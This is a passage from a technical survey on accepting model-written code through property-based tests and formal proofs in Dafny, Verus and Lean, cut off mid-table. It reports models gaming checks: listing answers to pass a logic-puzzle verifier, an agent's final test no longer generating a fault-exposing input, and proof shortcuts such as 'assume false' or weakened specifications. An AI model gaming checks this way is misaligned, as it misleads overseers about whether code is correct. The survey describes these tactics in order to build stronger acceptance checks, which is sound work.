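With that change, the properties allow only one answer for each input. A union of finitely many closed intervals splits into separate closed intervals in only one way, and sorting fixes their order. Few real tasks are this easy to specify completely, and most property tests check only part of what a program should do. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a sorting function. A test that checks only whether the output is in order will accept a function that drops some elements.

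The properties also accept a correct program that returns tuples instead of lists, because they never compare the result with a stored answer.

### The generator decides which faults appear

A property can fail only on inputs that the generator produces. As with random hidden tests, the strict comparison is easy to catch only when the endpoints come from a small range. With endpoints from 0 to 10, a run of 100 random pairs of intervals misses the fault about once in 400,000 runs. If the endpoints range from 0 to a million, it misses the fault 99.99% of the time. Both figures assume that every endpoint is equally likely, which Hypothesis does not guarantee.

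A wider range of numbers can make some faults harder to find. The strict comparison fails only when two numbers are equal, which happens less often in a wider range. The program that compares with the previous interval fails when intervals are nested in a certain order, which is as common among large numbers as among small ones. A developer who isn't sure which faults to expect can mix the ranges, or write a generator that sometimes starts an interval exactly where an earlier one ended.

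Improving the generator helps more than running more cases. Under the escape formula for hidden tests, if one case in 1,000 reveals a fault, 100 cases miss 90.5% of such faults and 3,000 cases miss 5.0%.

Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, give two real examples. One function takes a number n and two values, and should return the first value if n is prime and the second if it isn't. The faulty version returns the first value whenever n is zero or negative. The model's property tests all drew n from 1 upwards, so none could find the fault. For a Fibonacci function, however, the generator went up to 100, and a slow solution timed out. The model's hand-picked examples had stopped at 35.

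Inputs whose parts depend on each other are harder to generate. One test in Naziri and colleagues' study checks `nth_value`, a PostgreSQL function that picks the nth row from a range of rows. The start of the range can't come after its end, so the generator has to choose the two together. The same test discards every query that the server rejects, so it would not detect a server that rejects valid queries. If an acceptance check discarded errors in this way, a program that raised an error on every difficult input would pass.

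Someone writing a test can also change its generator so that it no longer produces the inputs that expose a fault. An agent in the same study found and reported that a PyTorch function failed when it had no dimensions to rearrange, but the agent's final test no longer generated such calls. An acceptance check that used only the final test would have missed the fault. One way to guard against this is to check that the finished test rejects a few programs known to be wrong, such as mutants.

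### Where properties come from

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, list several patterns in their instructions to a coding agent. The easiest to recognise is the round trip. For example, decoding an encoded message should give back the original. The agent used this pattern to test a dictionary-splitting function in an Amazon Web Services toolkit. The chunks should recombine into the original, but the function kept returning the first chunk. The interval task has no round trip, since nobody can recover the original intervals from the merged ones.

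An invariant is a condition that must hold for every result. The four properties of the interval task are invariants. Another is that samples from the Wald distribution, which covers only positive numbers, are never negative. NumPy, the main numerical library for Python, sometimes returned negative samples because of rounding.

A slow reference is a second program that solves the same problem in a simpler way. For the interval task, it could mark every covered point on a grid of half-integers and read off the unbroken runs. This method would take far too long with endpoints in the millions but is quick with small ones. The reference never compares the end of one interval with the start of another, so its author can't make the strict-comparison mistake.

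He and colleagues describe a model that used this pattern on a puzzle about players passing a ball according to fixed rules. Its program used a shortcut for long games. The property required the shortcut to give the same answer as a plain simulation of every pass, for games of up to 100 passes. For a game with three players and four passes, the shortcut gave 5 and the simulation gave 4. The model then solved the puzzle with a different method.

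A metamorphic relation specifies how the output must change when the input changes in a known way, so it can help even when nobody knows the right answer and no second program exists for comparison. In the interval task, shuffling the input must not change the result, and adding 7 to every endpoint in the input must add 7 to every endpoint in the result. The strict comparison satisfies both relations.

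A better relation for catching this fault comes from cutting one interval in two at a point inside it. Replacing [1,5] with [1,3] and [3,5] must not change the result, but with the strict comparison it does, unless another interval happens to cover the cut. The cut creates the touching endpoints, so the relation works even when the generator draws numbers up to a million.

In a sample of 500 tests by Claude Opus 5, Naziri and colleagues found that 54% mainly checked a condition on a single result, and 41% compared the result with another run or another program. The tested property appeared in the program's documentation for 78% of the tests and in its code for 14%. A model testing a new program usually has only the task description instead of documentation, so a vague description will lead to weak properties.

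### Memorised answers, weak properties and renamed tasks

A solver can copy answers from a visible test suite only because someone fixed the inputs in advance. A property test generates its inputs after the solver has submitted its program, so the solver can't pass by adding entries to the memorised table, even if it can read the test.

A solver that can read the property can still use it to cheat. If the test checks only that the result is sorted and disjoint, `return []` passes on every generated input. If it checks only that the result covers the same integers and is stable, returning the input unchanged passes. Such programs are shorter than a real solution, and testing more random inputs won't catch them. The developer has to add a property that they violate.

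*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied models that found such a weakness in a check on logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and labels each one as going east or not. The model has to write a general rule in a logic programming language, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The ordinary check runs the rule and compares the results with the labels. A model can therefore pass by listing the answers, such as "train 0 goes east" and "train 1 goes east".

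Helff and colleagues caught this by giving every train and car a new name while keeping the colours and other attributes. They then ran the model's original rule on the renamed puzzle, which they call isomorphic because it has the same structure as the original. A genuine rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails because the names no longer exist. The method applies a metamorphic relation to a whole task, since renaming the trains must not change which of them go east.

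The table shows results on the 250 hardest puzzles. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies, which are rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | Rules that pass only the ordinary check | Rules that pass both checks | Wrong-pass share of the ordinary check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | about 125 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 59 | about 110 | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 | about 20 | 0% |
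| GPT-5 nano | 184 | about 8 | 96% |

The same check was nearly perfect for GPT-5 and almost useless for GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 mini cheated only when it was given more reasoning time. Some of the lists looked like rules but had the names of particular cars inside a condition, and renaming the cars exposed those too.

Helff and colleagues link the behaviour to reinforcement learning in which an automatic check supplies the reward. None of the models without such training took the shortcut, but neither did two of the three open Olmo 3 models that had it, and OpenAI has not published how it trained the GPT-5 models. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, rewarding one through the ordinary check and the other through the check that used renamed puzzles. From about step 250, the first copy earned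 more and more reward for lists. By the end, its scores on the two checks differed by about 3.5 points out of 10, while the second copy's gap stayed near zero.

These are logic puzzles, and each check had only one training run. For ordinary code, the nearest equivalent is a visible test with changed values, which catches memorised answers but not unintentional errors such as the strict comparison.

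### Wrong programs that property tests caught

Most studies of model-written property tests count the bugs found in software already in use. Two are closer to the situation of someone deciding whether to accept a new program.

He and colleagues built a system in which one model writes a program and another writes properties for it, both working from the task description. The second model proposes five properties per round and turns them into assertions inside the program. The system discards any property that contradicts the visible tests, then runs the program on those tests and on 64 more inputs. If an assertion fails, the first model gets the shortest failing input and tries again, up to five times.

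Before any repairs, 64.4% of the programs were correct and 25.3% ran normally but gave a wrong answer. Adding the assertions halved the share of silent wrong answers to 12.6% with no measurable increase in false rejections, as the share of correct programs stayed at 64.4%. For someone who accepts every program that runs without an error, the share of accepted programs that are wrong would fall from 28.2% to 16.4%. Some of the programs the assertions caught would have failed the visible tests anyway, so the gain over an ordinary test suite may be smaller.

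A model generated the system's inputs because He and colleagues consider random inputs too shallow for such problems. Their result is therefore evidence for testing properties more than for generating inputs at random. The programs came from 2024 and 2025 models, which make more mistakes than current ones.

They also tested whether a model can write a good check for a problem it can't solve. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 63 of 100 LiveCodeBench problems. It wrote a property that distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones for 87 of the 100, and discarding properties that contradicted the visible tests raised this to 93. It solved 11 of the 34 hard problems and wrote a working property for 26, or 30 after filtering. This is an advantage over tests with expected outputs, because a model that can't solve a problem can't be trusted to work out those outputs either.

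Tanaka and colleagues compared property tests with ordinary example tests, using the 21 HumanEval reference solutions that fail the larger EvalPlus suite. They excluded five with ambiguous task descriptions and had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test for the other 16.

The property tests and the example tests each exposed 11 of the 16 faulty programs. Nine programs failed both kinds, so using the two together exposed 13. One fault that only an example test caught was in a function that replaces spaces with underscores. The generator never produced an input of just two spaces, but the model had included that input as a special case.

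The percentages mean little because the study covered only 16 programs, chosen for their edge-case faults. Still, the results suggest keeping a few hand-picked examples alongside the properties. They also support the view that properties are easier to get right than examples. The researchers removed 7 of the 146 property tests (4.8%) because the tests themselves were wrong, compared with 48 of the 468 example tests (10.3%).

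### Bugs in existing software

Maaz and colleagues ran their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. For each module, the agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties that the code is supposed to have, wrote Hypothesis tests, and decided whether each failure was a real bug. It filed 984 bug reports.

Two of the researchers judged a sample of 50 reports and considered 56% valid and 32% both valid and worth sending to the maintainers. The sample excluded the fifth of the reports that a model had ranked lowest, so the share of valid reports among all 984 is probably lower. Of the 21 reports that a stricter ranking put at the top, 18 were valid. The team reported five bugs to maintainers, who merged three of the proposed fixes.

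Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent design, with newer Claude models, on ten larger programs, including PostgreSQL, the compilers GCC and Clang, and the remote-login program OpenSSH. Most of these take text as input, such as a database query or a C program. The agent worked through 742 features, one at a time.

The researchers filed 180 reports, 44 of which duplicated reports that other people had filed after the model's training data ended. Of the other 136, maintainers have confirmed 65 as new bugs and fixed 23 of those. They have rejected 3 and not yet answered the remaining 68. A typical bug was in the database ArangoDB, where a function for replacing text returned nothing when its input was an empty string. The test had compared the function with Python's own text replacement.

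Of the 180 bugs, 24 were crashes, errors or hangs. The other 156 were wrong results, which a test can detect only if it checks for something that must be true of a correct result. Specialised tools that generate random programs to crash a compiler found more crashes than the agent (the best tool found 23 and the agent found 4), but they would not have detected a wrong result.

Neither study measures a wrong-pass share. Both show that model-written properties find faults that years of testing and use had missed, which is a demanding standard. But nobody knows how many faults the property tests missed in the same code, and they could catch a higher or lower share of a solver's wrong programs.

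### Writing time, run time and false alarms

Models have become much better at writing these tests. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (Vikram and Sunshine, 2023) found that GPT-4 could write correct tests for 21% of the properties in the documentation of Python libraries. *LLM-based Property-based Test Generation for Guardrailing Cyber-Physical Systems* (Etemadi, Sirjani and colleagues, 2025) gave a small Gemini model nine programs that control physical devices. The model found 94% of the properties that people had written, but only 47% of its tests ran after minor corrections. An agent that can run its own tests fixes most such errors before anyone sees them.

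In Naziri and colleagues' comparison, the agent cost about $2.20 per feature with Claude Opus 5 and about 4 cents with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model. The tests written with GLM-5.3-Flash reached less of the code. People still had to write the code that starts a server or runs a compiler, which took about 30 minutes for each kind of program. Maaz and colleagues paid $5.56 per bug report and estimate that each valid bug cost $9.93. By the same calculation, each bug worth reporting cost about $17.

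The run time of property tests depends on the program. Tanaka and colleagues' property tests took 2.5 seconds on average, while the example tests took 1.0. If a program needs a millisecond per case, 3,000 cases take three seconds, but they take 50 minutes if each case has to start a server and takes a second.

False alarms are the larger problem. Naziri and colleagues examined 30 of the agent's 627 distinct test failures and found that only 9 were real faults. The true rate of real faults could be anywhere from 17% to 48%, but most failures clearly came from wrong tests. The bug hunt had few rejected reports because they were filtered, first by a model and then by the researchers, who reproduced every bug before reporting it.

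In an acceptance check, a wrong property can cause correct code to be rejected, and there may be no one to catch the mistake. One of the Python agent's properties was that a function for the date of Easter always returns a Sunday. It doesn't for some years in the Julian calendar, and the maintainers said that this was intended. Running each property on the reference solution removes many such mistakes. If there is no reference solution, the properties can be checked against the visible tests instead, as He and colleagues did. In their system, switching from plain test results to properties raised the share of problems solved by 1.3 percentage points, and discarding the properties that contradicted the visible tests added another 3.1.

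Random inputs also make the verdict uncertain. Suppose a fault shows on one case in a hundred. A run of 100 cases misses it 36.6% of the time, so the same wrong program may fail one run and pass the next. A solver that submits it five times, with new inputs each time, has a 90% chance of passing at least once. The check should therefore save every input that has ever caused a failure and try those first.

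Fixing the random seed, the number that determines which inputs the generator draws, makes every run identical. But if the solver can find out the seed, it can work out the inputs in advance and once again memorise the answers. Drawing a new seed after the solver has submitted its program is safer, and recording that seed lets anyone repeat the run.

By default, Hypothesis fails a test if a single case takes too long, so a correct program can fail just because the machine is busy. The tests shown in Naziri and colleagues' paper turn this limit off. A developer who needs to reject slow programs can instead set a generous time limit for the whole run.

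## Proving code against a formal specification

Property-based tests can easily miss a fault that appears on one input in a million, even if they run thousands of cases. A formal proof rules out such a fault by showing that the property holds for every valid input, not just the sampled ones (for all x: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))). For the interval task, this covers lists of any length with endpoints of any size.

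Someone first has to write the specification in a formal language. Its precondition, pre, defines which inputs the program must handle, and its postcondition, P, defines what must be true of the output. The proof covers only inputs that meet the precondition, so a merge function that has been proved correct may still do anything with an invalid interval such as [5,2].

### How Dafny checks a loop

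Dafny is a programming language with a built-in proof tool. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that adds the whole numbers from 0 to n. The keyword `requires` introduces its precondition, n ≥ 0, and `ensures` introduces its postcondition, that the sum s equals n(n + 1)/2.

The loop can run any number of times, so Dafny can't check each pass separately. The programmer therefore adds a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. Here it is s = i(i + 1)/2, where i is the last number added. Dafny then has three things to prove:

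1. The invariant holds at the start, when i and s are both 0.
2. Each pass preserves it. The next pass adds i + 1, and i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2.
3. It gives the postcondition at the end, when i = n.

Dafny translates these into logical conditions and passes them to Z3, an automatic theorem prover. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes this process, which uses an intermediate language called Boogie. Z3 searches for values that would make a condition false. If it rules them all out, it has proved the condition. If it finds some, Dafny can sometimes report them as a counterexample. Z3 can also run out of time, which leaves it unknown whether the condition is true. Dafny separately checks that the loop ends.

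### The interval task in Dafny

The specification needs a type for intervals, three definitions and a contract for the method:

```dafny
datatype Interval = Interval(lo: int, hi: int)

predicate Valid(s: seq<Interval>) {
  forall i :: 0 <= i < |s| ==> s[i].lo <= s[i].hi
}
predicate Separate(s: seq<Interval>) {
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i].hi < s[j].lo
}
predicate Covers(s: seq<Interval>, x: int) {
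  exists i :: 0 <= i < |s| && 2 * s[i].lo <= x <= 2 * s[i].hi
}

method Merge(input: seq<Interval>) returns (merged: seq<Interval>)
  requires Valid(input)
  ensures Valid(merged) && Separate(merged)
  ensures forall x: int :: Covers(merged, x) <==> Covers(input, x)
```

`Separate` requires each interval to end before any later one begins, so the result is sorted and disjoint. The last line requires the result to cover the same points as the input. In `Covers`, x counts half units (x = 5 stands for the point 2.5), for the same reason as in the corrected property test.

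The solver then writes the body of the method, including the invariants:

```dafny
{
  var s := SortByStart(input);
  merged := [];
  var k := 0;
  while k < |s|
    invariant 0 <= k <= |s|
    invariant Valid(merged) && Separate(merged)
    invariant forall x: int :: Covers(merged, x) <==> Covers(s[..k], x)
    invariant forall i, j :: 0 <= i < |merged| && k <= j < |s|
                ==> merged[i].lo <= s[j].lo
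  {
    var last := |merged| - 1;
    if last >= 0 && s[k].lo <= merged[last].hi {
      var hi := if merged[last].hi < s[k].hi then s[k].hi
                else merged[last].hi;
      merged := merged[..last] + [Interval(merged[last].lo, hi)];
    } else {
      merged := merged + [s[k]];
    }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

`SortByStart`, another proved method, returns the same intervals sorted by starting point. A complete file would include its proof and probably a few extra hints for Z3.

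The main invariant, the one about `Covers`, is that after k intervals the merged list covers exactly the points that those k intervals cover. When k reaches the end of the list, this gives the last postcondition.

If the solver writes `<` instead of `<=` in the comparison, the `else` branch also runs when an interval starts exactly where the last merged one ends. To show that `Separate` still holds, Dafny has to prove `merged[last].hi < s[k].lo`, but the failed comparison guarantees only `merged[last].hi <= s[k].lo`. The two values can be equal, as they are for [1,3] and [3,5], so the proof fails.

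If the solver weakened the invariant to allow touching intervals, the loop would pass, but the proof would fail at the end of the method, where the postcondition still requires `Separate`. The program that compares each interval with the one just before it also fails to preserve `Separate`. The memorised table fails because it returns most lists unchanged.

A proof can also fail when the code is correct. Without the last invariant, Z3 can't rule out that the next interval starts before the last merged one, in which case extending only the end of the merged interval would lose some points. The list is sorted, so this never happens, but Dafny rejects the program until someone adds the invariant.

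### Verus and Lean

Verus adds the same kind of specification to Rust, a widely used programming language, and also relies on an automatic prover. Rust's integers have a fixed size, unlike Dafny's, so a Verus proof must also show that no calculation overflows. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,006 programming-contest problems with Verus specifications and proofs.

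In Lean, the specification becomes a theorem that the solver has to prove explicitly. Commands called tactics fill in many of the steps, but a small program, the kernel, checks the finished proof in full. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, a benchmark of 189 Lean tasks, argue that this suits language models because Lean shows the intermediate steps, while a prover like Z3 is a black box that gives little help when it fails. Each proof takes more work in Lean, since the solver has to supply steps that Dafny would often find automatically.

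Lean can also check code in other languages. Rust-Prover, a tool from the company Asymptotic, translates Rust programs into Lean. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on a function that reverses the digits of an integer and returns 0 if the result is too large. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote about 150 lines of Lean for this function in roughly two minutes. The main invariant was that continuing the loop from the current state always leads to the expected answer.

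Anyone with the file can recheck a Lean proof, but Serbanuta and colleagues point out that Verus reports only that verification passed, and nobody can recheck that result outside Verus.

### Accepting a proof written by a model

A solver that writes both the code and the proof can get an undeserved pass by changing the specification or skipping part of the proof. The person who needs the program should therefore settle the specification first and keep it where the solver can't edit it.

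Protecting the `requires` and `ensures` lines is not enough, because the solver can still change the definitions they use. If it changes `<` to `<=` inside `Separate`, the contract's text stays the same, but the strict comparison now passes. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026) uses a lock that covers the contract and every definition it depends on, including those in libraries, and only a person can approve a change to any of them.

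During repair, AxDafny checks that every original clause is still there but allows new ones, so that the model can specify its helper methods. This rule alone would let the model add a precondition that the input list is empty, and almost any program would then pass. Breen and colleagues' final evaluation therefore also rejects any change to the specification supplied with the task.

All three languages have constructs that let a programmer postpone or skip a proof. They are useful during development, but an acceptance check has to reject them:

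| Language | What the checks reject |
|---|---|
| Dafny | `assume`, `{:axiom}`, `{:verify false}`, `{:extern}` |
| Verus | `assume`, `admit`, `external_body`, `assume_specification` |
| Lean | `sorry`, `admit`, `native_decide`, `bv_decide`, any axiom beyond the three standard ones |

The simplest abuse is `assume false`. Any statement follows from a false one, so everything after that line passes. Dafny's `decreases *` can also be abused, because it turns off the proof that a method finishes, and a method that never returns satisfies every postcondition.

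Searching the text for forbidden words can miss some ways of cheating. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, worried that a model might open a comment in one block of code and close it in another, which would erase the specification in between. No model did this, but having the proof tool enforce the ban is safer. Verus has a `--no-cheating` option for this purpose, and Lean can list every axiom that a proof depends on.

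The last step is to run the proof again in a clean environment, where the solver can't have left altered files or tools. Serbanuta and colleagues first check that the theorem and the translated program are byte-for-byte identical to the ones their tool produced. They then recheck each proof from scratch in a fresh copy of the repository. If a proof fails there, its theorem counts as unproved.

A Dafny check should use a fixed version and time limit and run on the whole file. Wesselink and colleagues found that conditions that pass one at a time can fail when Dafny checks them together.

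Unlike a hidden test, the specification can be public, and the solver can make any number of attempts. Each failure may show how to improve the proof, but there are no expected outputs to memorise. If the specification is complete and the proof tool is sound, repeated attempts cannot get incorrect code accepted.

### What must still be trusted

A fault in the proof tool could cause it to accept an incorrect program. Users of Dafny must trust its translation into logic as well as Z3. For a program written in Lean, the trusted part is much smaller, mainly the kernel and the three axioms.

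Rust-Prover also relies on a translation from Rust to Lean that has not been proved correct. Serbanuta and colleagues tested the translation by running translated programs on 19,555 of the benchmark's test cases, and the outputs always matched those of the original Rust programs. But these cases came from only 105 of the problems. For 27 problems, they had to rewrite part of the code or specification before the tool could translate it. For example, they replaced a decimal square root in one program with a whole-number version.

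The proof covers the source code, but the computer runs the compiler's output, so a bug in the translation from Dafny to Python could introduce an error that the proof had ruled out. The proof can also depend on outside libraries. If the interval program called an outside sorting routine marked `{:extern}`, Dafny would use the routine's stated contract without verifying that the routine meets it.

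The unproved code around the program can also cause errors. For example, Dafny does not verify an ordinary Python script that reads intervals from a file and passes them to the proved function. The script could pass an invalid interval such as [5,2], so it has to check the precondition when it runs.

The best-known evidence on whether proofs prevent faults in practice comes from CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like its source. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) compared the results from several compilers on randomly generated C programs. It reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler tested had silently produced wrong code at least once.

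In CompCert, the wrong-code faults were in parts that the proof didn't cover. After the developers dealt with these, testing that used about six years of processor time found no more. This is strong evidence for proof, but it is old and comes from a single program written by experts.

More recently, Breen and colleagues translated 127 proved, model-written Dafny programs into Python and ran them on the original contest tests. None gave a wrong answer, but only 38 passed. The other 89 (70%) ran out of time or memory, and might have given wrong answers if they had finished.

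The specifications described only the correct output and set no limit on speed, so the models could use slow methods that were easy to prove correct. Translating the programs into Python slowed them down further. For someone who needs programs that run within those limits, 70% of the accepted programs would be wrong passes, so an acceptance check that uses proofs still needs a timed test.

### How often models succeed

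Bursuc and colleagues use "vericoding" to mean writing both code and proof from a formal specification. In September 2025, they reported that 82.2% of tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean were solved by at least one of nine models. The best single model in each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively. On most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the error messages between attempts.

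Few newer results on this benchmark are available. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) presents a system that splits a Lean proof into smaller goals and repairs them one by one. On a small pilot set from the benchmark, the system raised the same model's success rate from 46.2% to 69.2%. It also solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved VERINA tasks.

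Other benchmarks also show rapid progress. In the table, "one try" means a single answer without feedback.

| Benchmark | Result from | The model writes | One try | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA, Lean | 2025 | proof | 4.9% | 20.1% (64 rounds) |
| VeriContest, Verus | May 2026 | proof | 13.8% | 48.5% (10 rounds, 200 problems) |
| AxDafny's contest problems, Dafny | June 2026 | code and proof | 11.6% | 56.4% (20 attempts) |
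| VeriContest, Verus, 50 longest proofs | October 2026 | proof | 36% | 98% (10 attempts) |
| VeriContest, translated into Lean | October 2026 | proof | not measured | 100% (up to 40 checks) |

Feedback helps much more than independent attempts. GPT-5.5 proved 20.5% of the 200 VeriContest problems with ten independent attempts and 48.5% with ten rounds of repair. Success also depends on difficulty, with AxDafny's rate falling from 75% on easy problems to 28% on hard ones.

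The last two rows of the table come from Serbanuta and colleagues, who used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all 1,325 theorems for the 1,007 problems in their version of VeriContest. They work for the company that makes the tool, so an independent replication would be valuable. The Verus proofs have also been public since May, so the model may have seen them in training. That could have helped especially with the Verus run, because no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before.

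The result is still impressive, but it doesn't mean that models can prove any correct program, because VeriContest contains few that are really hard to prove. Its programs are short, with a median of 33 lines. Xie and colleagues also left out problems that needed decimal numbers or complex data structures, and discarded any that an agent and a human expert couldn't prove within about 40 minutes.

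### What a low success rate costs

A proof-based check rejects every program without a valid proof, even if the program is correct. In the formula for the wrong-pass share, these false rejections lower a, the chance that a correct output passes.

Suppose 600 of a solver's 1,000 programs are correct. If the solver can prove 13.8% of its correct programs, the check accepts 83 and rejects 517 correct ones. At 48.5%, it accepts 291. If b, the chance that a wrong program passes, is zero, all the accepted programs are correct either way, and the low success rate wastes only time and money.

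But b is rarely exactly zero, because a specification can leave something out. Suppose 1% of the wrong programs satisfy a flawed specification and come with a valid proof. If the solver can prove all of its correct programs, 0.7% of the accepted programs are wrong. If it can prove only 13.8% of them, the share rises to 4.6%.

Formal specifications can also make it harder for a model to write the code. GPT-5.5 solved 97.5% of the VeriContest problems from the ordinary description, 84.5% when Xie and colleagues added the formal specification, and 77.4% from the specification alone. Models often copied number types that exist only in Verus proofs into the program, which then didn't compile. One remedy is to have the model write the program from the description first and then work on the proof.

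Many proofs fail for reasons unrelated to the program. In one of Wesselink and colleagues' graph algorithms, the main method gave the prover Z3 the facts it needed, but also so many others that Z3 ran out of time on 36 conditions. Hiding the definitions that each step didn't need removed all 36 timeouts and cut Z3's work by 93%.

Testing can show whether a condition that could not be proved is worth more effort. Wesselink and colleagues run the program on random inputs and look for states that violate a proposed invariant. They also change values mid-run, keep only the changes that still satisfy the invariant, and check whether the next pass breaks it. If it does, the invariant is too weak, even though it was true in every normal run. In seven cases where a proof kept failing, the statement turned out to be false.

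### Computing costs and human work

The newest results put the cost of a proof for a short program at about a dollar:

| Run by Serbanuta and colleagues | Checks allowed | Proved | Cost per proof | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Lean | 40 | 1,325 of 1,325 | $1.20 (median) | 3.4 minutes |
| GPT-6 Luna first, Opus 5.5 for its failures, Lean | 10 per model | 1,325 of 1,325 | $0.48 (mean) | 32 minutes |
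| Claude Sonnet 5.5 at low effort, 50 slowest theorems, Lean | 10 | 50 of 50 | $2.17 (median) | 16.3 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 50 longest proofs, Verus | 10 | 49 of 50 | $0.92 (median) | 6.1 minutes |

The full Opus run took about 35 hours with three agents working in parallel and cost $1,792. No proof needed more than seven of the 40 permitted checks. GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model, proved 1,146 of the theorems by itself, which lowered the recorded cost of the whole benchmark to $643. The true cost is somewhat higher because some of Luna's sessions have no recorded cost.

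These costs depend on very recent models. On a sample of ten theorems, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 attempts, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at medium effort for about 50 cents each.

Proofs used to take far more human work. The proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, took eleven person-years, as Erfan and colleagues note, and the proof code for the CompCert compiler is more than three times the size of the compiler itself. According to Tan, published projects often have three to ten lines of proof per line of program. VeriContest's proofs are typically about three times as long as the programs, but models can now write them.

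Proving larger programs correct still takes people, though fewer of them. Wesselink and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to prove 37 published algorithms. The longest file had 9,731 lines, most of them proof. Nineteen of the algorithms had a complete proof within one calendar day of the written description. The slowest took 123 days, including long periods when work had stalled. They are still working on another algorithm, whose file already has 16,658 lines.

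In most of this work, people approved the specification, watched the agent's progress and sometimes suggested another approach. For Edmonds' blossom algorithm, a well-known graph algorithm, they only chose the problem and monitored progress. The agent wrote that specification itself and could draw on an earlier proof in another language.

If people no longer have to write or read the proof, most of their remaining work is on the specification, which isn't always much shorter than the program. In VeriContest, the median specification has 26 lines and the median program has 33, so reading the specification of a small program may take about as long as reading the code.

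## Checking that a formal specification says what was meant

A proof shows that a program meets its specification. If the specification is incomplete, meaning that it leaves out part of the task, some wrong programs can still have a valid proof. A vacuous specification is so weak that it hardly restricts the program.

### Two wrong programs with valid proofs

Suppose the author of the interval specification had stopped after the first requirement, that the result is sorted and disjoint. A solver could then submit this:

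```dafny
method Merge(input: seq<Interval>) returns (merged: seq<Interval>)
  requires Valid(input)
  ensures Valid(merged) && Separate(merged)
{
  merged := [];
}
```

Dafny accepts it, because an empty list is always sorted and disjoint.

The obvious repair is to require that the result covers the same integers as the input:

```dafny
predicate Contains(s: seq<Interval>, n: int) {
  exists i :: 0 <= i < |s| && s[i].lo <= n <= s[i].hi
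}
// added to the contract of Merge:
  ensures forall n: int :: Contains(merged, n) <==> Contains(input, n)
```

This rules out the empty list but, like the first version of the property test, still allows [1,4] as the answer for [1,2] and [3,4]. A solver could write `merged[last].hi + 1` in the loop's comparison, which merges all such neighbours, and prove that the code meets the specification.

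The missing requirement concerns pairs of consecutive integers. Two consecutive integers must lie in one output interval exactly when some input interval contains both.

```dafny
predicate Joined(s: seq<Interval>, n: int) {
  exists i :: 0 <= i < |s| && s[i].lo <= n && n + 1 <= s[i].hi
}
// added to the contract of Merge:
  ensures forall n: int :: Joined(merged, n) <==> Joined(input, n)
```

The interval [1,4] contains both 2 and 3, but neither [1,2] nor [3,4] does, so the proof now fails. Because all endpoints are integers, an interval that covers any point between n and n + 1 must contain both numbers. The new clause therefore has the same effect as counting in half units.

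`Joined` can't replace the clause about `Contains`, though. The single-point interval [5,5] contains no pair of consecutive integers, so a program that dropped that interval would still satisfy `Joined`.

### A procedure for checking a specification

The proof tool can't find such gaps, because it has nothing to compare the specification with. Someone has to look for them separately, and the cheapest steps come first:

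1. Check that the specification has a postcondition, and that the postcondition refers to what the task requires.
2. Run the postcondition on outputs already known to be right or wrong.
3. Alter some right outputs and see whether the postcondition rejects them.
4. Check that the precondition doesn't exclude real inputs.
5. Have a person read the specification beside the task description.

The second and third steps need an executable version of the postcondition. A computer can't try every integer n, but it only has to try those between the smallest and largest endpoints in the input and output, because `Contains` and `Joined` are false for both lists outside that range.

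Here are the results for the input [1,3], [3,5], [6,8], [10,10]. The first output is right, and the others are altered copies of it.

| Output | `Separate` | Same under `Contains` | Same under `Joined` |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,5], [6,8], [10,10] | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| [6,8], [1,5], [10,10] | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| [1,3], [3,5], [6,8], [10,10] | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| [1,5], [6,8] | accepts | rejects | accepts |
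| [1,8], [10,10] | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| [1,3], [4,5], [6,8], [10,10] | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Each wrong output violates only one of the three clauses, so deleting any clause would let at least one wrong output through. The interval task has exactly one right answer for each input, so any altered output is wrong. Where a task allows several right answers, someone must first check that an altered output is wrong.

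A mistake in the precondition is easy to overlook because it makes the proof easier. If the author had written `<` instead of `<=` in `Valid`, the precondition would exclude single-point intervals such as [10,10], and the proof would not cover any list that contains one. Running the precondition on inputs from the visible tests or from real use can expose this mistake.

### Accepted programs without a postcondition

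Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced a system that other researchers had described in 2025, in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. They ran the system with Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each exercise in three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Attempts that Dafny accepted | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs whose postcondition uses a definition from the specification |
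|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
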